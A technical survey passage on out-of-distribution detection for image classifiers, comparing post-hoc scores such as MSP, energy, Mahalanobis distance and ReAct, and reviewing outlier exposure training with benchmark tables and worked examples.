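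The way Liang and colleagues chose the settings probably helped as well. They set aside 1,000 images from each outlier dataset and picked the T and ε that worked best on them. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives a separate ε for every outlier dataset, which is impossible to do for unseen outliers. Liang and colleagues had already written that the choice of tuning outliers seems not to matter. But when Zhang and colleagues tuned ODIN on outliers whose classes did not appear in the test, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, below plain MSP's 88.0%. Zhang and colleagues also left out resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN that the ODIN experiments had used, because artefacts in those images make them too easy to detect.

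### Maximum logit and energy

According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the next scores grew out of the observation that a high temperature works mainly by undoing the softmax and returning to the logits. But the return is incomplete, because softmax discards the overall size of the logits at any temperature. Logits of (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6), for example, both give an MSP of 0.936. No score based on the probabilities can distinguish these images. Two simple scores use the logits directly:

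Maximum logit: S(x) = −max_k z_k

Energy: S(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

For the first image, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0. They add up to 58.3, whose logarithm is 4.07. For the second image, the logarithm is 10.07. The energies are therefore −4.07 and −10.07, and the first image counts as more anomalous. The maximum logit, with scores of −4 and −10, ranks them the same way.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how the MSP loses this difference:

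log MSP = max_k z_k − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones. In their example from a CIFAR-10 classifier, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11, which leave much more room for a threshold between them.

Energy and maximum logit usually give similar results because the log-sum-exp always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K, where K is the number of classes. Log K is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. Energy can also include a temperature, but most detectors leave it at 1.

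The maximum logit has the clearest advantage over the MSP when a classifier has many similar classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) note in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that ImageNet has many classes that look alike. If a clear photograph of a dog fits two breeds equally well, each gets a probability of about 50%, and the low MSP wrongly suggests that the image is out-of-distribution. Both logits can still be high, so the maximum logit avoids this problem. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are distinct, replacing the MSP with the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%. About half of this gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene, AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

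The maximum logit also works for classifiers that can give one image several labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". These classifiers score each label separately, without a softmax. Adding a softmax to compute the MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6 points on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

Liu, Owens and colleagues compared energy with the MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier and six outlier datasets. With ID images as the positive class, energy improved average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On SVHN, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% while AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. Energy was therefore better at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, but ranked more pairs of ID and outlier images wrongly overall. On pictures of textures, AUROC fell by more than three points.

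Liu, Owens and colleagues also argue that energy, unlike the MSP, is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training lowers the energy of training images. This argument is incomplete because the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 6 to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. Each training step raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others by the same total amount, so it doesn't push the average logit up or down. Familiar images probably have low energy because training widens the gap between the top logit and the rest. If the average logit stays the same, a wider gap means a larger log-sum-exp, and therefore lower energy. Energy is thus a useful empirical signal, but it doesn't estimate how likely an image is.

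The logits can also include offsets unrelated to the image. *TriScore* (2026) observes that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others on ID data. If "ship" tends to get larger logits than "cat", an outlier that the classifier labels a ship looks more normal than one it labels a cat. TriScore therefore averages each class's logit over ID images and subtracts this average before computing the energy.

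### Generalised entropy

Some classifiers run on another company's servers and return nothing but probabilities. The detector then cannot use logits, but it can use more than the largest probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tried measuring how far the whole set of probabilities was from uniform, and found that the results closely followed those of the MSP. Liu, Lochman and Zach obtained a larger improvement from a measure called generalised entropy, or GEN:

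S(x) = Σ_m p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

The sum runs over the M largest probabilities, and γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose two predictions have an MSP of 94%. The first assigns the remaining 6% to a single class, and the second assigns 2% to each of three classes. With γ = 0.5 their scores are 0.47 and 0.66, so the second counts as more anomalous although their MSPs are equal.

A small γ makes the score very sensitive to slight uncertainty. For a two-class prediction of 99.9% to 0.1%, the Shannon entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, is about 1% of its maximum, while the GEN score with γ = 0.1 is 58% of its maximum. This sensitivity is useful because modern classifiers are very confident on most inputs, so the evidence often lies in small departures from certainty.

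The same sensitivity creates a problem when there are many classes. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25 to the sum. Nine hundred such classes would add 226, while no single class can add more than 0.87. Random variation in negligible probabilities would then determine the score, so GEN includes only the M largest probabilities.

For a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, Liu, Lochman and Zach report that GEN reached an AUROC of 94.7% on the OpenImage-O outliers, against 91.2% for energy. On ImageNet-O, a set of images collected because they fool classifiers, GEN had a higher AUROC than energy (84.5% to 82.0%) but a worse FPR95 (54.0% to 45.9%). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes several other entropy measures, among them collision entropy, −log Σ p_k². All of these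 measures use only the softmax probabilities, so none can separate the logits (4, 1, 0) from (10, 7, 6), which give the same probabilities.

### Distances between features

A ResNet-50, the standard network in this research, reduces each image to 2,048 features before computing logits. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image's features, h, lie from those of the training images.

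*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance. It computes the mean feature vector μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies within classes and how the features vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

d_k(x) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

S(x) = min_k d_k(x)

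The matrix C⁻¹ makes the distance relative to the usual spread of the features. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that lies 2 units from its class mean in the first feature has a squared distance of 1, because that much variation is normal. The same 2 units in the second feature give a squared distance of 16. All classes share one matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, there are often too few training images in a single class to estimate a separate matrix for it.

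The 2018 paper also changes the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, much as ODIN changes it to raise the confidence, and combines distances from several layers using learned weights. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the multi-layer version had a near-OOD AUROC of 60.4% on CIFAR-10 and 49.7% on ImageNet, where it did no better than guessing.

Plain Mahalanobis distance also did badly with many classes. One cause is that it counts every unusual feature, including those that have little to do with the class. Relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian distribution, this time to all the training images regardless of class, and subtracts the distance d₀ from it:

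S(x) = min_k (d_k(x) − d₀(x))

Suppose odd lighting adds 9 to both distances for an image of a familiar class, leaving it 10 from its own class and 12 from the training data as a whole. A normally lit image of an unknown class lies 7 from the nearest class and 3 from the whole. Plain distance to the nearest class ranks the familiar image as more anomalous, 10 to 7. Subtracting the distance to the whole gives relative scores of −2 for the familiar image and 4 for the unknown one, which correctly ranks the unknown image as more anomalous. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this subtraction raised near-OOD AUROC from 58.7% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 55.4% to 77.0% on ImageNet.

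Nearest-neighbour detectors, usually called KNN, make no assumption about the shape of each class. They rescale every feature vector to length one and score a new image by its distance to the k-th closest training image. Setting k above one keeps a single odd training image from making an outlier look normal. These detectors must store the training features, which takes about 10 gigabytes for ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images at 2,048 four-byte numbers each. Zhang and colleagues warn that stored training features can expose a detector to privacy attacks, which a hospital would have to consider.

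### Clipping and scaling activations

Three more detectors alter the features and then let the network compute its logits as usual, typically with energy as the score. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum b:

h̃_i = min(h_i, b)

The method relies on the finding that outliers more often cause a few extremely high feature values, or activations. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of four activations. A familiar image with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) has a logit of 4, and an outlier with activations (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 5) has a logit of 5.6, so the outlier looks more normal. Capping each activation at b = 1.5 leaves the familiar image's logit at 4 and lowers the outlier's to 2.1. In practice, b is a high percentile of the activations on training images.

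ASH removes the smallest activations of each image and rescales the rest. SCALE keeps all the activations and multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. The share counted as largest is adjustable. If it is the top half, r is 2 for the familiar image and 1.08 for the outlier, so the factors are 7.4 and 2.9. The logits become about 29.6 and 16.4, so the familiar image again scores higher. Like ReAct, SCALE gives higher scores to images that activate many features moderately than to those that activate a few strongly.

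### How the scores compare

Zhang and colleagues tested most of these scores on the same classifiers, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
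| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No score is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, while the nearest-neighbour score ranks first on CIFAR-10 but second-last on near-OOD ImageNet images. On ImageNet, ASH improves on the MSP's AUROC by more than ten points for far-OOD images but by only two for near-OOD images. One suggested explanation is that researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors on far-OOD data.

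The scores also differ in speed. The MSP, maximum logit and ReAct add almost nothing to the classifier's running time, whereas ASH and nearest neighbours can be far slower. Speed matters more for a driving system, which has to score every frame, than for a hospital that has minutes for each scan.

A detector's results also depend on how the classifier was trained. When Zhang and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each training image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC rose from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in their study. The MSP gained only 1.5 points from the same change.

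### The effect of the training recipe

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, studied this dependence using 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included data augmentation, longer and more elaborate schedules, initial training without labels, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. None aimed to improve OOD detection. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every version and tested them on eight outlier datasets: two near-OOD, three far-OOD, two extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and one of synthetic patterns. They retuned the detectors' settings for each network because the defaults usually suit a standard one. The tuning used some outliers, which a user may not have.

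A study of 56 networks tested the common belief that a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector. The baseline network classifies 76.19% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Among networks up to that accuracy, average AUROC rose with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Among more accurate networks, AUROC declined as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.08. Over all 56 networks, the correlation was 0.04. The less accurate networks were mostly adversarially trained, so the initial rise may reflect that training more than accuracy itself. The later decline was very weak on average, but it was pronounced for SCALE and ReAct and negligible for GEN.

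Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training techniques such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend two training images and their labels. These techniques make the classifier more accurate, but they also compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID images and outliers overlap more. ReAct depends on outliers having unusually high activations, a pattern that a new training recipe can remove.

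When the 21 detectors were ranked on each network, SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22), so even the best detector often ranked below several others. GRAM, a 2020 detector that compares statistics of features from many layers, had a mean rank of 6.54 (5.84 to 7.24). The intervals overlap, so SCALE's lead over GRAM is uncertain. SCALE performed close to its best on the baseline network, but its performance varied widely on the others. GRAM's performance fell by only 1.7 points on average from the baseline to the other training recipes.

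GRAM's strong result is surprising because its near-OOD AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was only 58.7% on CIFAR-10 and 61.7% on ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues used different outliers and a different implementation, which they say follows the original more closely. A detector's measured performance may therefore depend partly on how it is implemented.

The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC. The match between detector and network accounted for 21%, far more than the choice of detector or the choice of network alone. The top detector in a benchmark may therefore not perform as well on a network trained in another way.

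The study also tested whether detectors recognise outliers or only separate correctly classified inputs from everything else. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the 56 networks and the types of outlier, separately for ID images that the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled.

| Score | Correct ID images against outliers | Mislabelled ID images against outliers | Correct against mislabelled ID images |
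|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The MSP separates outliers well from images the classifier labels correctly, but poorly from images it mislabels. GRAM performs the same on both groups and cannot detect the classifier's mistakes. The better choice depends on how flagged inputs are used. A hospital that sends every doubtful scan to a doctor may want a score that flags both mistakes and outliers. A team that collects flagged images to discover new diseases would have to discard many ordinary errors if it used the MSP.

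Krumpl and colleagues recommend the top detectors from established benchmarks for networks trained in the standard way. For networks trained with heavier regularisation or newer recipes, they recommend either using scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, or testing each candidate detector separately.

### Transformers and models pretrained on large datasets

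The main study covers only ResNet-50, although a smaller trial with vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, supported its main findings. A score that works well on one architecture may still do worse on another. In earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues, two transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, but were not clearly better at detecting outliers. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. This is probably because researchers developed most post-hoc scores on networks like ResNet and tuned them to their activations.

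CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, turns an image and a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors and uses the similarity between the image and each description as the logit for that class. A user can therefore classify images with any list of class names and apply the MSP or the maximum logit without further training. Scores that need the features of labelled training images are harder to use in this set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, CLIP detected far-OOD images much better than an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. They also tested DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, by training only a final layer on ImageNet's classes. It detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than the ordinary classifier and classified ID images more accurately.

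For such models, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) no longer strictly means unlike the training data. CLIP was trained on a vast collection of captioned images, which may well include the objects that a benchmark counts as outliers. If a user's list of classes contains only animals, a photograph of a car is OOD because none of the labels fits it, even though CLIP has probably trained on thousands of images of cars. A good score on such a benchmark shows that the model can detect when none of the labels fits, but gives much less evidence about how it would respond to something absent from its training data.

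## Training the classifier with example outliers

Post-hoc scores depend on what a classifier learned from its ID data, and ordinary training includes only images that belong to one of the classes. Outlier exposure (OE), which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds images that belong to none of them. A CIFAR-10 classifier still learns to label dogs and ships, but it is also trained to give each of the ten classes a probability of 10% on a large, mixed collection of other images. This is meant to make it unconfident about kinds of outliers that the collection lacked, too. After training, a detector can use the MSP or another score as before.

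### The training objective

The usual loss for a labelled image x is −log p_y(x), where y is the correct class. OE adds a term for each outlier x′:

loss = mean of −log p_y(x) over ID images + λ × mean of H(U; p(x′)) over outliers

H is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U to the classifier's probabilities:

H(U; p) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − (1/K) Σ_k z_k

The cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's predicted probabilities reaches its minimum, log K, when all K classes have the same probability. For ten classes the minimum is about 2.30. The cross-entropy has no maximum, because it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero.

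The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. To choose these values without using the test outliers, they made their own outliers by distorting ID images. For example, they cut an image into 16 tiles and shuffled them, inverted its colours, or averaged it with another image. Tuning this way avoids the weakness of the first ODIN experiments, which tuned the detector separately for each outlier dataset.

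"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" also tests a classifier with an extra class for outliers. Outlier exposure improved this design too, but it didn't perform as well as training the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the existing classes when given an outlier.

### One step on an outlier

Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier the logits (4, 1, 0), and so the probabilities 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The log-sum-exp of the logits is 4.07 and their mean is 1.67, so the loss is 2.40. The minimum for three classes is 1.10. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is

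∂H/∂z_k = p_k − 1/K

which here gives (0.60, −0.29, −0.32). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If the logits could move directly by this amount, they would become (3.40, 1.29, 0.32). The MSP would fall from 93.6% to 85.7% and the loss from 2.40 to 1.89. Setting λ to 0.5 halves the step.

If a labelled image of the first class had the same logits, its gradient would be only (−0.06, 0.05, 0.02). A confident answer on an outlier therefore changes the network about ten times as strongly as an equally confident correct answer. But training changes the logits only through the network's weights, which all images share, so lowering the confidence on an outlier also lowers it on any ID image with similar features. To reduce both parts of the loss, the network has to learn features that distinguish the outlier from the ID image.

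Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in CIFAR-10 networks. In an ordinary network, SVHN's house numbers caused unusual activations in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but looked more like ID images in later layers. After outlier exposure, outliers looked much like ID images in the early layers and were easier to distinguish in the later ones.

As in ordinary training, the step leaves the average logit unchanged. If training made all three logits equal at 1.67, the energy score would rise from −4.07 to −2.77. The loss tends to make outliers more anomalous by that score even though it contains no explicit energy term.

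### Fine-tuning and the 2018 results

For the CIFAR experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet normally for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. They then trained it for ten more epochs with the combined loss, starting at a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. An epoch ended when the network had seen every ID image, so it saw only a small part of the outlier collection. They trained their text classifiers normally for five epochs, then with outliers for two more.

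The outliers for CIFAR came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, and the outliers for text were sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows results for the MSP, in percent, before and after exposure. All tests had one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random guessing would give an AUPR-Out of 16.7%.

| ID data | AUROC | AUPR-Out | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
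| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 → 97.8 | 59.2 → 90.5 | 34.9 → 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 → 87.9 | 30.1 → 58.2 | 62.7 → 38.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7 → 97.7 | 49.9 → 91.9 | 42.4 → 4.9 |

For the two image datasets, the last column is FPR95 in the OOD-positive form. For the newsgroup posts, it is FPR90, the false positive rate when the detector catches only 90% of outliers.

The CIFAR-10 result means that, in a test with 1,000 ID images and 200 outliers, catching 190 of the outliers would produce about 95 false alarms instead of 349. Precision would rise from 35% to 67%. With ten outliers per 1,000 ID images, it would rise only from about 3% to 9%.

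These figures are averages over eight outlier datasets, three of which contain only noise or computer-generated blobs. On the other five, which include textures, scenes and house numbers, average FPR95 fell from 40.3% to 14.9%, so the gain doesn't depend on the artificial images. The gain was smallest on CIFAR-100, the dataset most like CIFAR-10, where FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%.

Fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training a new network with outliers from the start took longer, but gave an error rate of 4.26% and lowered FPR95 further, to 6.15%. This gain in accuracy may not carry over to other training setups. When Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with outliers from the start, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.16%, compared with 95.45% without them.

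Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers, but the MSP measures only the largest probability, so another score may work better after exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues also used −H(U; p) as the anomaly score, which rises as the probabilities approach uniform. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but it lowered FPR95 from 28.2% to 19.6% on a 365-class scene classifier and from 14.0% to 7.5% on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

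Exposure can also make a post-hoc method work much worse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the MSP, maximum logit and energy all had average AUROCs of about 98.6% on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outliers. Adding ReAct lowered the maximum logit's AUROC to 86.9%. Without exposure, ReAct lowered it by only about one point. After exposure, outliers probably no longer caused the few extreme activations that ReAct relies on.

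### Exposure for density models

A generative model can also detect outliers, and it needs no class labels. PixelCNN++ learns to predict each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, and multiplying the predicted probabilities gives a probability density for the whole image. An unfamiliar image should have a low density, so the anomaly score is the negative log-density per pixel.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave SVHN's house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images. Its AUROC on SVHN was 15.8%, far below chance. This is probably because the house-number images contain large smooth areas, whose pixels are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on house numbers.

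For this model, exposure compares an ID image with an outlier:

loss = max(0, N + nll(x) − nll(x′))

Here nll is the negative log-density of an image and N is its number of pixels. The loss is zero only if the outlier's nll exceeds the ID image's by at least 1 per pixel. For example, if the ID image has an nll of 3.0 per pixel and the outlier has 2.5, the loss is 1.5 per pixel. If training raises the outlier's nll to 4.0 per pixel, the loss falls to zero.

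Two epochs of fine-tuning raised the AUROC on SVHN to 75.8%. Most pairs were now ranked correctly, but the detector was still not useful, because catching 95% of the house numbers required flagging 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 52.4% to 68.5%. The average over all eight outlier datasets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%, well below the 97.8% that the classifier achieved with outlier exposure.

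### Choosing the outliers

A set of example outliers cannot include every input a detector might receive, so its usefulness depends on which features the classifier learns from it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effects of the outliers' diversity, realism and closeness to the in-distribution data.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" tested the effect of outlier diversity by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. Ten classes gave an average AUPR-Out of 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and further classes barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The number of images mattered less than their diversity. The main experiments often used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and limiting the collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

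A few hundred outliers can be enough for a simpler task. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, studied anomaly detection in which one ImageNet class counts as normal and images of other classes are anomalies. A plain classifier trained to separate the normal class from 256 random images outperformed the best earlier methods. Training with a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%. But the detectors needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes, as they do in most OOD detection. Random photographs also helped little in finding defects in manufactured products, where a faulty screw may differ from a good one by only a scratch, and they probably wouldn't teach a medical classifier much about unfamiliar diseases either.

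The realism of the example outliers matters because a network can learn to recognise an artificial flaw instead of unfamiliar content. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the noisy images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

An earlier method trains the classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator that makes images with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to make images near the boundaries between the classifier's classes, and the classifier learns to be unconfident about them. On CIFAR-10, this raised average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% but worsened FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%. Fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then gave an AUROC of 97.2% and an FPR95 of 11.8%. The paper that introduced the GAN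 method reported better results, but with a new network tuned for each outlier dataset, whereas this comparison used one network with default settings for all of them.

The outliers also have to resemble the ID data closely enough that the classifier can't separate the two by superficial features. In the text experiments, raw Wikipedia sentences had such features, so the classifier could minimize the loss without learning anything about the sentences' content. Preprocessing the sentences to look more like the ID text improved detection significantly. Yet using only the most difficult outliers may not be best. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the classifier improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse at detecting noise.

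80 Million Tiny Images, the original source of outliers for CIFAR, is no longer an acceptable choice. Its creators withdrew it in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that it contained racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures. The creators also asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Later studies have used substitutes, such as a filtered set of 300,000 web images. The result with 50,000 images suggests that using a smaller collection does not hurt performance much, but a new collection may still change the exact results.

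### Training on the energy directly

The uniform loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is 2.40 for both the logits (4, 1, 0) and (10, 7, 6), although their energies are −4.07 and −10.07. Liu, Owens and colleagues therefore also proposed fine-tuning the classifier on the energy itself. They add this term to the usual classification loss:

energy loss = mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over ID images + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over outliers

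E is the energy, and m_in and m_out are limits that the user chooses. The loss penalises ID images with energies above m_in and outliers with energies below m_out. Since m_in is lower than m_out, the loss encourages a gap between the two groups, where a threshold can be placed.

With m_out at −5, for example, an outlier with the logits (4, 1, 0) adds nothing to the energy loss because its energy is already above −5. One with the logits (10, 7, 6) adds 5.07² = 25.7. An outlier with the logits (8, 8, 8) has uniform probabilities, which minimize OE's loss, but its energy of −9.10 adds 16.8 to the energy loss.

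The training loss should therefore match the detection score. The first of these outliers satisfies the energy loss, but the classifier still gives it a 94% probability of belonging to one class, so a detector based on the MSP could miss it. The energy loss also adds two settings whose suitable values depend on the size of a network's logits.

### Synthetic outliers

Some users have no suitable collection of outliers. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, generated about 10,000 images with BigGAN, a more advanced GAN that had trained only on the ID data. They set it to produce unusual images that didn't closely resemble that data. They then changed each image to make it look more normal to the classifier:

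x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ E(x))

This step moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the energy. The classifier then trains on the changed image with OE's ordinary uniform loss, so it learns to give low confidence to images it would otherwise have accepted. ODIN uses the same kind of step, but here it changes only the training outliers. ALOE and ATOM also train on attacked outliers, mainly to make detectors harder to fool.

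The table gives average AUROC in percent with energy as the score. Every version with outliers uses images from the same generator.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| Generated outliers | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Generated outliers with random noise | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| Generated outliers with adversarial changes | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Random noise accounts for most of the improvement over the unchanged images. The adversarial changes add only 0.2 points to the result with noise on CIFAR-10, but 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Noise may help here, unlike in the 2018 test, because the underlying images already differ from the in-distribution data, giving the network more to learn from than the noise pattern.

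The changes had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 94.6% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.5% to 74.8% on CIFAR-100. Botschen and colleagues also tried training with a stronger, multi-step attack, but this consistently gave worse detectors than the single-step attack. Changing the ID images in the opposite direction, to raise their energy, also made detection much worse.

The eight test datasets behind these results included two of pure noise, and resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN whose artefacts make them too easy to detect. Some post-hoc detectors that used no outliers did nearly as well. The Mahalanobis distance reached 95.6% on CIFAR-10, and ViM, which combines features and logits, reached 90.1% on CIFAR-100. Both beat plain exposure with generated images. The method is most useful where real outliers are unavailable, but these tests are not evidence that it would work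 as well on near-OOD images.

### Overlap between training and test outliers

Outlier exposure may work well in benchmarks because the test outliers resemble the training outliers. If so, the results are weak evidence that it would detect outliers nobody anticipated. This objection applies to the CIFAR experiments, which took their training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset that CIFAR's images came from. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the training outliers, but other photographs of the same kinds of objects presumably remained.

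Outlier exposure also helped with outliers very unlike those used in training. A classifier of house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, became better at detecting icons and emojis, with FPR95 falling from 11.4% to 0.3%. Overlap in content between the training and test outliers can't easily explain this result. But icons are also easy to distinguish from house numbers, as the low initial FPR95 shows.

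Exposure helped much less in some of the harder tests. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%, and AUPR-Out fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. With 365 kinds of scene as ID and 69 others as outliers, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. The CIFAR result also complicates the objection, because exposure barely helped even though those test outliers came from the same collection as the training outliers.

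Wang and colleagues examined the objection by measuring distances between the training and test outliers in the network's feature space. They attribute much of outlier exposure's success on standard benchmarks to overlap between the two sets. They then tested the method on larger images, using ImageNet and three datasets of closely related classes (birds, cars and aircraft). Their tests included unfamiliar classes and familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as blurred photographs and drawings.

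Without exposure, the maximum logit had an overall AUROC of 82.7%. This fell to 78.9% when the training outliers were scenes from the Places dataset, and to 71.5% when they were photographs from YFCC15M, a large web collection. The 71.5% appears to be an arithmetic error, since the individual results in Wang and colleagues' table average about 74%. Even with that correction, exposure is clearly worse than ordinary training.

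Despite the overall decline, the effect varied with the ID dataset. With ImageNet as ID, the Places outliers improved AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier set of unfamiliar classes and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the harder set. With birds as ID, AUROC on the easier set fell from 88.3% to 79.2%. Pictures of streets or kitchens probably do little to help a network learn the small differences between two species. Roady (2019) had similarly concluded in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* that training against a background class can help if a suitable class exists, but that finding one for a large image dataset is impractical.

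A more recent comparison seems at first to favour exposure. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) compared it with more than 30 other methods, including the paper's own, which uses no outliers. An ID image tends to produce a typical order of runner-up classes, so RankOOD trains the classifier to keep a fixed order for each predicted class and flags images that depart from it. Exposure had the best average near-OOD FPR95, at 34.29%, followed by RankOOD at 44.79%. These figures use the ID-positive form, so they are not comparable with the 2018 results.

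The supplement to *RankOOD* warns that results for outlier exposure are biased towards outliers seen in training. Its results for each dataset, shown in the table as FPR95 in percent, indicate how large this bias could be.

| ID data | Outliers | MSP | Exposure | RankOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 43.3 | 3.0 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 53.1 | 36.7 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 50.7 | 0.2 | 49.5 |
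| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 55.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 66.0 | 64.7 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 43.7 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

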